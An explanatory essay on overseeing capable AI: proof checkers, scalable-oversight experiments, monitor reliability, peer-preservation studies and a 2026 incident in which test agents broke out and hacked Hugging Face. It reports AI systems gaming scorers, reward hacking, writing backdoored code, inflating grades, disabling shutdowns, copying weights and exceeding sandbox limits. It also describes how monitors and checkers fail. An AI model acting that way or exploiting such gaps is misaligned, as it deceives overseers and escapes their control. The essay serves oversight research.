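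The supplier could just as well be a superintelligence. Max Tegmark, a physicist who works on AI safety, and Steve Omohundro write that a system "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood", however intelligent it becomes (Tegmark (2023), in *Provably safe systems*). Bengio's predictor has to improve whenever the agent does, but this checker can stay the same however often the agent rewrites itself, because the rules of logic don't change. Of all the narrow tools proposed as guards, there is the clearest case that this one would work against a stronger agent.

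This approach still depends on the checker's own code being correct. An agent that searches for anything the checker will accept may find a bug before it finds a valid proof. Engineers therefore keep the checker small enough for people to examine, and can run several checkers written by different teams. They also have to watch for shortcuts that the proof language allows by design. Lean, for example, has a placeholder called "sorry" that lets an unfinished proof through with a warning. This is useful to a mathematician halfway through a proof, but a safety checker must treat any result that depends on the placeholder as unproven.

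### What the seL4 proof cost and what it assumed

An operating system's kernel decides which programs can use which memory and devices, so a flaw in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that the 8,700 lines of C code in a small kernel called seL4 do only what its specification allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash, and an attacker cannot take it over with malformed input. Later proofs showed that, when the kernel is set up correctly, one program cannot read or change another's data without permission.

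Writing the kernel took about two person-years, and the proof took about 20, including the development of tools and libraries. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work found another 144.

At the same rate, verifying a program of ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, so the real figure could be higher. The plan also reports that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers in a DARPA programme, on real systems that included a helicopter. This is better evidence than the AI Cyber Challenge provides, because the testers were trying to break in.

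The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which translates C into machine instructions) and a few hundred lines of low-level code all worked as described. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but the assumption about hardware is harder to remove. A proof about what a program computes does not cover how long the processor takes. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of attack in which a program infers secret data from small differences in that timing.

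The proof also doesn't cover the people who operate the system. A verified kernel could confine an AI agent to a compartment and block it from every file it has no permission to use. But if an administrator lets the agent read the payroll and send email, it can email everyone's salary to a newspaper without breaking any of the kernel's rules. The kernel is very valuable for restricting an agent, but people still have to decide what the agent may do.

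### Checking mathematics that few people can follow

In 2026 proof checkers were used on proofs from a system far more capable than they were. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, announced results from an unreleased model. Many came with versions in Lean, so a computer could check every step. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results concerned 372 of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI claimed to have solved 63 per cent of the 372 completely, and special cases of another 27 per cent. About 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof.

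OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. Within a day it withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Either way, a careful reader had to catch a mistake that Lean would reject automatically in any formal proof that depended on it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the unverified proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

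OpenAI had been more cautious in August, when it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first in October too (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). That would have been close to using Lean as a conservative checker. It would also have held back more than half of the main results, including many that are probably right, and a company that wants to announce a historic advance has a reason not to wait.

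Lean can verify that a formal statement follows from the axioms of mathematics, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal versions of the problems matched the originals.

In September OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and published a Lean version alongside the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds that in places OpenAI's paper claims more than the Lean code proves, because the code sets stricter conditions on how quickly certain functions can change. This is like claiming a result for all numbers but proving it only for positive ones. The Lean proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the argument in the paper is correct.

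Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, still thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the checker probably worked correctly, and people were wrong about which argument it had checked.

A computation cannot in general guarantee that a formal proof is faithful to an informal text. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, proposes to make the comparison easier by matching each named definition and step in the formal proof with its counterpart in a detailed written proof, but people still have to judge whether each pair corresponds. Proof-carrying code has less of this problem, because the tool works out what needs proving from the program the computer will actually run. People still have to write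 the policy, though, and a mistake in it has the same effect as a mistranslated theorem.

### Extending proofs from programs to the world

David Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply the same method to AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for three components. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification defines what must not happen, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. The model should cover all the effects that matter to the specification, but it need not describe everything else. Where possible, it should err on the side of caution.

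For example, an AI system might fill a water tank that holds 1,000 litres. In the world model, water enters at no more than 5 litres a second and the valve takes at most 10 seconds to close. The specification forbids an overflow. If the controller always starts to close the valve at 940 litres, at most 50 more litres can enter, so the tank never holds more than 990. The proof uses the worst case, though the real inflow may usually be slower.

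The model can also include failures. Suppose the valve has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of sticking each time it closes. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 closings is then at most 1 per cent, whether or not the failures are independent. This calculation avoids the independence assumption that made Turchin's multiplication of safeguards unreliable, though someone still has to establish the valve's failure rate.

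The rule about 940 litres does not depend on how the AI system works. Ammann describes systems where a main controller runs a process, a monitor watches it, and a simpler backup takes over when necessary, with a proof that covers the combination. The main controller could be a huge neural network with a clever way to save electricity. Its actions are unrestricted until the water reaches 940 litres, when the backup closes the valve.

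Some systems are too complicated for a proof this simple. For a neural network that helps control a power grid, Ammann suggests certificates such as Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system, somewhat like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number keeps falling until the system reaches its resting state, the system must settle there. An AI system may need a long search to find a suitable function, but a checker only has to verify that the number always falls.

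All these proofs are about the model. If a builder connects a second pipe that the model leaves out, the tank can overflow even though every step of the proof is correct. A hostile agent would have reason to find that pipe, or to tamper with the sensor that measures the water.

### Whether proofs could control a general agent

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that the only way to guarantee safe control of artificial general intelligence is to build AI systems that provably meet human requirements. An AI system's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so people can require the system to prove that each action it recommends is safe, even if nobody understands the system. They write that the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems can be modelled precisely enough to define which actions are allowed.

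In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example. His team trained a neural network to add numbers, used an automated method to turn what it had learned into ordinary Python code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. This shows that people can sometimes replace an opaque network with a program they can verify. But addition has an exact definition, whereas no one can write down everything that counts as a good answer from a chatbot.

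The claim about modelling social systems is the weakest part of the argument. To prove that a message will not harm its readers, an agent would need a formal definition of harm and a model of how each reader will react. Even simple specifications are easy to get wrong. For example, if the rule for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order, a program that returns an empty list obeys it. The rule must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. People soon notice an omission like this in a sorting rule, but if a rule is supposed to cover deception, dependence and loss of political freedom, they might discover what it omits only after a capable agent has exploited the gap.

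Biology raises a different problem. People broadly agree that an engineered pandemic would be harmful, but they cannot model one from first principles. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine can safely make a new sequence, the agent would need to predict what the DNA does inside cells and how those cells affect a person. *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and mentions that a large share of human RNA still has no known function. Even with complete rules for how biology works, the agent would need accurate data about the person's body.

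Proponents of formal methods answer that the methods' limited use so far is some evidence of difficulty but a poor guide to the future. They argue that AI systems are becoming much better at mathematics, and that stronger attackers will give people more reason to pay for proofs. OpenAI's mathematics release supports the first part of this answer. If AI systems can find proofs with little human labour, the 20 person-years that seL4 took are no longer a good estimate of the work required. This answer is convincing for software, where the obstacle was mostly labour, but much less so for biology, because a better prover doesn't supply missing facts about cells.

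A cruder but still conservative checker could let a DNA machine make only sequences on an approved list. Engineers could prove that the machine obeys the list, but the evidence that those sequences are safe would come from laboratory experience. The list would block a lot of valuable research, because a new treatment often needs a sequence that nobody has made before. A guardrail like Bengio's, which estimates the probability of harm, could allow some new sequences, but without a proof that they are safe.

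Tegmark wants to make it illegal to release artificial general intelligence (AGI) without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. But drug companies test safety by giving the drug to people in trials and measuring what happens, not by proving it from a model of the body. Trials work partly because a drug can't do what an AGI might, which is to recognise a test and behave better until it ends. The comparison supports requiring numerical evidence from developers, but it doesn't show how they could prove that an AGI is safe.

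### How ARIA changed its programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has tried to put the idea into practice. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple and aimed in part to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". By May 2026 Ammann, who now directs the programme, considered timely international agreement less likely. The programme has turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

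ARIA also moved £18 million from training AI models for this kind of work to building tools for proofs. ARIA (2025) explained that Dalrymple had come to think it more likely than not that no team would win the planned funding for model training, because he expected ordinary AI progress to produce many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can produce proofs for production software and hardware. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. These targets are sensible because the rules are fairly clear and a single proof can protect many users. But the programme has largely set aside the part of its plan that would have required everyone's most powerful AI to pass through a checker, and a verified compartment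 can't contain an agent whose owner runs it somewhere else.

### Which tasks a checker could guard

A checker can give assurance when people can state the rule exactly, the rule covers the harm they care about, and they have good evidence for the assumptions. Few tasks fully meet all three conditions.

| Task | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open | Could it give assurance? |
|---|---|---|---|
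| Accepting a mathematical result | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement is the one people meant | Yes, once people have checked the statement |
| Running an agent's program in a compartment | The program uses only the memory and devices it has permission for | Hardware flaws and unwise permissions | Yes, for that limit, on hardware people have good reason to trust |
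| Controlling a tank or a simple machine | Certain quantities stay within limits in the model | Events missing from the model, and tampering | Often, if people know the physics well and secure the site |
| Making a new DNA sequence | The sequence is on an approved list | What an unlisted sequence would do | Only for sequences with a good safety record |
| Advising or persuading people | The message has a permitted form or length | Whether the advice is honest or harmful | No |
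| Training a more capable successor | The training program carries out the specified calculation | What goals and abilities the trained model will have | No |

The last task matters most for a self-improving agent. Suppose an agent proposes a change to the program that will train its successor. The agent might prove that the new program gives the same results as the old one in half the time, and people could safely accept the change as far as the calculation is concerned. But if the agent claims that the change will make the successor better at research, a checker has no exact rule to apply. It would have to reject the change, along with almost every other change that makes one model better than the last.

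A company could let the agent improve itself freely and apply the checker only to the programs that the successor produces. The checker would remain reliable as the successor became more capable, but the company would have to refuse everything the successor offered without a proof, including its advice. That would rule out most of what companies now pay general agents to do. *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly argues that plans to build only verified tools would produce tools that are worth having but can't compete with generally capable AI.

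## Experiments in which weaker systems judge stronger ones

Most of what a general agent produces comes without a proof, so a person or another system has to judge it. If the agent is more capable than any system people trust, the judge will be weaker than the agent. Scalable oversight is the attempt to make such judgments reliable. Researchers can study it without a superintelligence by having a weaker model judge or monitor a stronger one and counting how often the weaker model is right.

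The judges in these experiments are weaker than the systems they judge, but they are general language models or people rather than narrow tools. The results are still relevant to narrow tools because they indicate how far skill at one task depends on general ability.

### Rating a guard and its opponent

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set up contests between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it. They rate both sides with Elo, the system used in chess. If the opponent's rating is *d* points higher than the guard's, the guard's chance of winning is

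1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

A guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A guard rated 200 points lower wins 24 per cent of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent of the time.

Each model gets two ratings in each game, one as a guard and one as an opponent. It also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. Engels and colleagues look at how skill in a game changes as general ability rises. They expect that a model below some level cannot play at all, so a little more ability makes no difference. Above that level, its rating in the game should rise in a straight line, then level off when there is nothing left to improve.

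A counting game illustrates the last stage. Two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can then bring the total to 21. The same reasoning applies to 11, 6 and 1. A model that has worked this out plays perfectly, so a far more intelligent model cannot play better. When Engels and colleagues had models write programs for this game, the ratings roughly followed the three stages.

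### Results from four games

The main experiments used four games that resemble oversight more closely.

In Mafia, the guards are five villagers who try to identify a sixth player who is secretly the Mafia. The Mafia eliminates someone every night, and each day the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote someone out. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the guard is a judge who has to choose the correct answer.

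In Backdoor Code, the opponent alters a program so that it gives a wrong output for one input but still passes its original tests. The guard decides whether the program contains a hidden flaw. Wargames is a role-playing game about a fictional company that is close to building artificial general intelligence. The opponent plays an AI that wants to escape, and the guard plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates five simulated months and decides whether the AI escaped.

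| Game | How ratings change as general ability rises | Estimated success against an opponent 400 points ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guards improve, opponents hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, opponents hardly change | 9.4% |

Debate looks best mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a guard that plays at random in the other games almost never wins. None of these figures is close to what assurance would require. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US standard for nuclear reactors of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year.

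The percentages are also extrapolations, because the 14 models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 and no two were 400 points apart. All were ordinary models from 2025 or earlier, and none was improving itself during the game. The opponents misbehaved because they were instructed to.

The details of two games make the results harder to interpret. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents got past the weakest guards only about half the time. Opponents often lost because they could not produce a working backdoor in five attempts. Working backdoors written by more capable models were no harder to detect than those written by less capable ones. Models have since become much better at programming, so opponents would probably now lose fewer games by failing to write a working backdoor.

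In Wargames, more capable opponents did not escape more often, even after the researchers changed the rules to make ability matter more. This is more likely to be because the outcome depended on how the narrator tells stories than because intelligence is little help in escaping. In 12 per cent of the games, the person the AI was trying to manipulate was the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, a character the narrator seems to have taken from a chatbot website.

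### How large an advantage a guard needs

This work is most useful for distinguishing general ability from skill at one task. A watchdog can succeed against a more capable agent if its task gives it a large enough advantage to offset its lower general ability.

Suppose that each point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides. Let *b* be the guard's advantage, meaning the number of points by which it would outrank an opponent of equal general ability. If the opponent is *g* points ahead in general ability, the guard wins with probability

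1 / (1 + 10^((*g* − *b*)/400)).

| Guard's advantage (*b*) | Opponent 400 points ahead | 800 points ahead | 1,200 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 400 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 800 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,200 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

Some real tasks probably favour the weaker system this heavily. An agent copying a terabyte of model weights out of a data centre has to move a terabyte, however intelligent it is, and a simple program can measure outgoing traffic. The agent might still send the file a little at a time, so the monitor's advantage is large but not unlimited.

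The table also shows that a fixed advantage shrinks as the agent improves. A guard that wins 99 per cent of the time today wins only half the time once the agent has gained another 800 points. Against an agent that keeps improving, the guard's starting lead matters less than how much each point of general ability adds to the agent's skill at the task. If each point adds only a tenth of a point, a gain of 800 in general ability reduces the guard's lead by only 80. A correct proof checker is the extreme case, because no amount of intelligence will get a false proof past it. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend looking for oversight tasks in which guards start ahead and improve quickly with general ability, while opponents improve slowly.

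The study also covers chains of guards, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If an agent is 400 points ahead of the first guard and the game gives the guard a 400-point advantage, a single check succeeds half the time. Adding a model halfway between them raises the chance to 76 per cent for each check and 58 per cent for the chain. But if the guard has no advantage, adding the extra model reduces the chance from 9 to 6 per cent. Chains therefore help only in games that favour the guard. The percentages reported for the four games assume the best number of steps.

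This calculation assumes the steps are independent. In practice, an untrustworthy model that passes the first check becomes the guard in the second, where it has no reason to do the job honestly.

Another problem is that small risks accumulate over generations of AI. Suppose each new generation brings a 1 per cent chance of failure, and one failure means permanent loss of control. After 69 generations, the chance of still being in control is about 50 per cent. If AI systems speed up AI research, those generations arrive sooner.

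### Weak judges and strong debaters

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue before a weaker judge, and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly.

The first broad test with language models in both roles was rather disappointing. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used nine sets of questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They compared debate with having the judge answer alone and with consultancy, in which the judge questioned a single stronger model that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

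Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all the tasks, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time. When only the debaters could read an article containing the answer, debate also helped most judges do better than they did alone, though giving the judge the article helped more. When both sides had the same information, which is closer to the problem of overseeing a superintelligence, debate brought little or no benefit. The weakest judge, a small model called Gemma 7B, did better alone than with debate.

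In the most important comparison for safety, the stronger model could choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced the judge about as often when defending a wrong answer as a right one. With an opposing debater, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, though it also rejected more right ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain why the results are so mixed. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In one case the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 per cent of the puzzles by itself, while the model it judged solved 62.5 per cent.

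The critic helped in three of the five pairings, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic might supply an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through that case even if it couldn't write the program.

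In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors. The judges also checked much less after a critic had given its assessment, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but Elasky and colleagues sensibly suggest testing, before anyone deploys such a system, whether the critic recognises errors better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

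Judges that are too weak to follow an argument may need a format other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two stronger models work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 per cent but slightly worsened the results of stronger judges. It also removes the competition that was supposed to expose lies. If the two models make the same mistake, or both try to convince the judge of the same falsehood, the judge sees no argument against it.

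### People and AI models as judges

Researchers often use weak models as cheap stand-ins for people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that this can mislead. Their experiments involved 507 people and debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as those in the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged the groups so that about half the people started with a false belief about the topic.

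Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but listening to a single consultant did not help. People who read a debate were still wrong in more than four cases out of ten, and each debater was limited to three short statements.

The AI judges' results varied with the model. Without any prompted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though chance could explain that drop. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The debates that helped people made at least one weak AI judge much worse, so evidence about human judges may not apply to a small model that replaces them.

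### Training a model against its judge

In all the experiments so far, the stronger model stays the same. Letting it improve while the judge stays the same would be a more serious test, because the model can then learn what the judge gets wrong.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics problems. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the approval of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. The weaker model stayed the same throughout training. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

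When the model simply presented its solutions, it soon learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Developers without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward. One would expect the same failure, known as reward hacking, from a self-improving agent whose guard does not change.

The researchers then trained the same model both to solve problems and to argue that its solutions were wrong, and the judge decided which role had won. The judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained with the answer key. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but it matters more that accuracy stayed near the peak, because developers who have no answer key cannot tell when to stop training. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but an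 extra round of argument made up for this.

This is the best evidence so far that a weaker judge can withstand an opponent that learns. But in early trials the judge favoured length, so the critic learned to write longer and longer objections until it won almost every argument. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think such training probably leads to fooling the judge by default. They also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

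The gap between judge and model was fairly small, since the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. People also chose the training method and noticed when it went wrong. An agent that directs its own improvement might find a weakness in its judge that nobody is looking for.

### One dangerous action in a million

In most of these experiments, wrong answers are common, but dangerous actions by a company's agents will be very rare. A monitor watching those agents will therefore raise many false alarms for each real one, as would a system that searches a whole population for secret AI projects.

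Suppose agents take 100 million actions a day and 100 of those actions are dangerous. A monitor catches 99 per cent of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It raises 99 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes more than 1,000 people working eight hours a day. With so few real alarms, they may well stop looking carefully.

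The 90 per cent accuracy that GPT-5.2 reached as a judge after debates would be far too low for this job. A monitor with that accuracy on both harmless and dangerous actions would raise about ten million false alarms a day. To get roughly as many true alarms as false ones, a monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in a million.

Monitors in use are already much more selective than the one in the example. Anthropic's online monitor blocks about one decision in 47,000. At that rate, 100 million actions would produce only about 2,100 false alarms, even if every block were a mistake. But a monitor can avoid false alarms by rarely raising an alarm, so this figure is of little use without the share of dangerous actions the monitor misses.

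Companies can also have a second monitor check what the first one flags. If the second is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, it passes on about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones, which a few people could review in a day. Together, the two monitors miss one more attack than the first would alone. But if both flag the same harmless actions, such as a security engineer's authorised tests, the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

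### Monitors that share a blind spot

Shared weaknesses also limit how far extra monitors can reduce missed attacks, as with any layered safeguards. If five monitors each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their misses are independent, all five miss the same attack once in 100,000 cases. But if 5 per cent of attacks fall into a blind spot that the monitors share, all five miss at least 5 per cent of attacks.

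Testing the monitors one at a time won't reveal a shared blind spot, because each misses 10 per cent of attacks whether or not they share one. Testers have to compare the monitors' results on the same attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, about 10 should get past both of two independent monitors. If a shared blind spot accounts for half of each monitor's misses, about 53 will get past both, and adding three more monitors with the same blind spot would reduce that only to 50.

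Even 5 per cent is too optimistic if the attacker can choose its method. An agent that discovers the blind spot can use it every time, and all five monitors will then miss every attack.

Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Agreement was substantially higher between models that were accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and changing the type of network may not be enough to reverse it. So the models that know enough to monitor a capable agent are also the most likely to overlook the same things as the agent.

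Carro and colleagues found that increasing their AI panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy under any of the voting or discussion rules they tested. In seven-judge panels drawn from a pool of five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but it did not help panels made up of copies of one model. In three-judge panels of copies, a lone judge gave up a right answer 25.8 per cent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7 per cent of the time. Requiring the panel to agree made its decisions worse.

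These judges had instructions to hold particular beliefs, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, the results support using different models and keeping their votes separate. Operators who want an alarm from any one monitor to count should also keep the other monitors from persuading that monitor not to raise it.

### Models that report or shield other models

A monitor may also recognise a dangerous action and fail to report it. Unlike a blind spot, this problem will remain even if detection improves. It would also undermine debate, because a weak judge depends on a strong critic to report the flaws it finds.

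*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed AI agents in teams with a peer that cheated. Of the agents told to expect an auditor, 31 per cent mentioned the cheating in their final report, compared with 29 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The model used mattered far more. The two Claude models, Opus and Sonnet, reported the peer in 87 to 97 per cent of cases, and the other models did so in 0 to 20 per cent. This suggests that developers can train models that usually report misconduct. However, nobody had asked these agents to act as monitors, and an explicit instruction might have raised the lower figures.

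Models may be less likely to report a peer when the report would get it shut down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in scenarios where doing the assigned task would get another model shut down. The researchers told the models about past interactions with the other model but never asked them to protect it. All eight protected it at least some of the time.

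*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an earlier version of the study, with seven models. In one task, a model had to grade another that would be shut down if its score fell below a threshold, and some graders inflated the score to prevent this. Others changed settings to disable the shutdown, or copied the other model's weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had worked well with the other model before. Some models graded honestly when they thought people were watching and cheated when they thought nobody was.

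Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion concern systems that cooperate because each expects to gain. Here one model protected another without an agreement and with nothing obvious to gain, so separating the models' interests might not prevent this.

The scenarios were artificial and involved a fictional company. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind researchers had traced earlier findings of self-preservation largely to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without such language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the new study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team does not know why the models acted this way, but the models may have been playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data, or applying a rule against causing harm too broadly.

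If a model protects other models only because it has learned that its report will get them shut down, operators can withhold that information and ask it to judge each action without saying whose it is. A model with broad knowledge might still guess what was withheld. Unlike the rest of the earlier group, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly and said that the shutdown would be unethical. An open refusal is inconvenient, but operators can at least see from it that they need another monitor.

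## What monitoring caught and missed in the 2026 agent intrusions

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. In many oversight experiments, researchers tell agents to misbehave and know what to look for, but no one had told these agents to. Alarms went off before, during and after the attack, so there is a record of what monitors noticed and what people did about it.

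### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether AI models can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and a little came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

OpenAI later let in investigators from METR and from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for six days in total. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

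The agents were trying to pass their test. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents concluded that their task was impossible and looked for a way to trick the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

They first obtained internal data early on Saturday 11 July and continued until Monday 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access. By then they had downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets.

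Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security data, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with connecting the signals that revealed the intrusion. The company published the disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which covers the company's later technical account, several layers of security produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were not escalated enough for anyone to see the whole picture in time. The agents took only about 18 hours to get from their first internal data to administrator rights across several of Hugging Face's internal clusters. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which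 suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

Hugging Face then asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, but their guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours rather than days. A simple tool could not have done this work, since a basic search of the logs found only about a quarter of the stolen credentials that the company eventually recovered.

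### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack with its own agents. On 19 July its cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its research systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI realised its role when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It announced this on 21 July.

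OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, the monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced this to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using shared software as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.

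A week later, the agents' heavy activity made that software unavailable. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

The tools did fairly well, and the June responders correctly traced the alarm to a hacking test. But an agent taking such a test is supposed to behave like a hacker, so knowing the source probably made the alarm seem less serious. How bad a mistake this was depends partly on how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless.

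In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although another team had seen such messages in May. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Outsiders have since found at least one sign of agent activity that OpenAI had not fully reported. Independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and appeared to be testing Hugging Face's systems on 13 May, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI had disclosed that an agent used somebody's credential that day, but researchers thought the probing went further. They found no evidence that it led to a breach.

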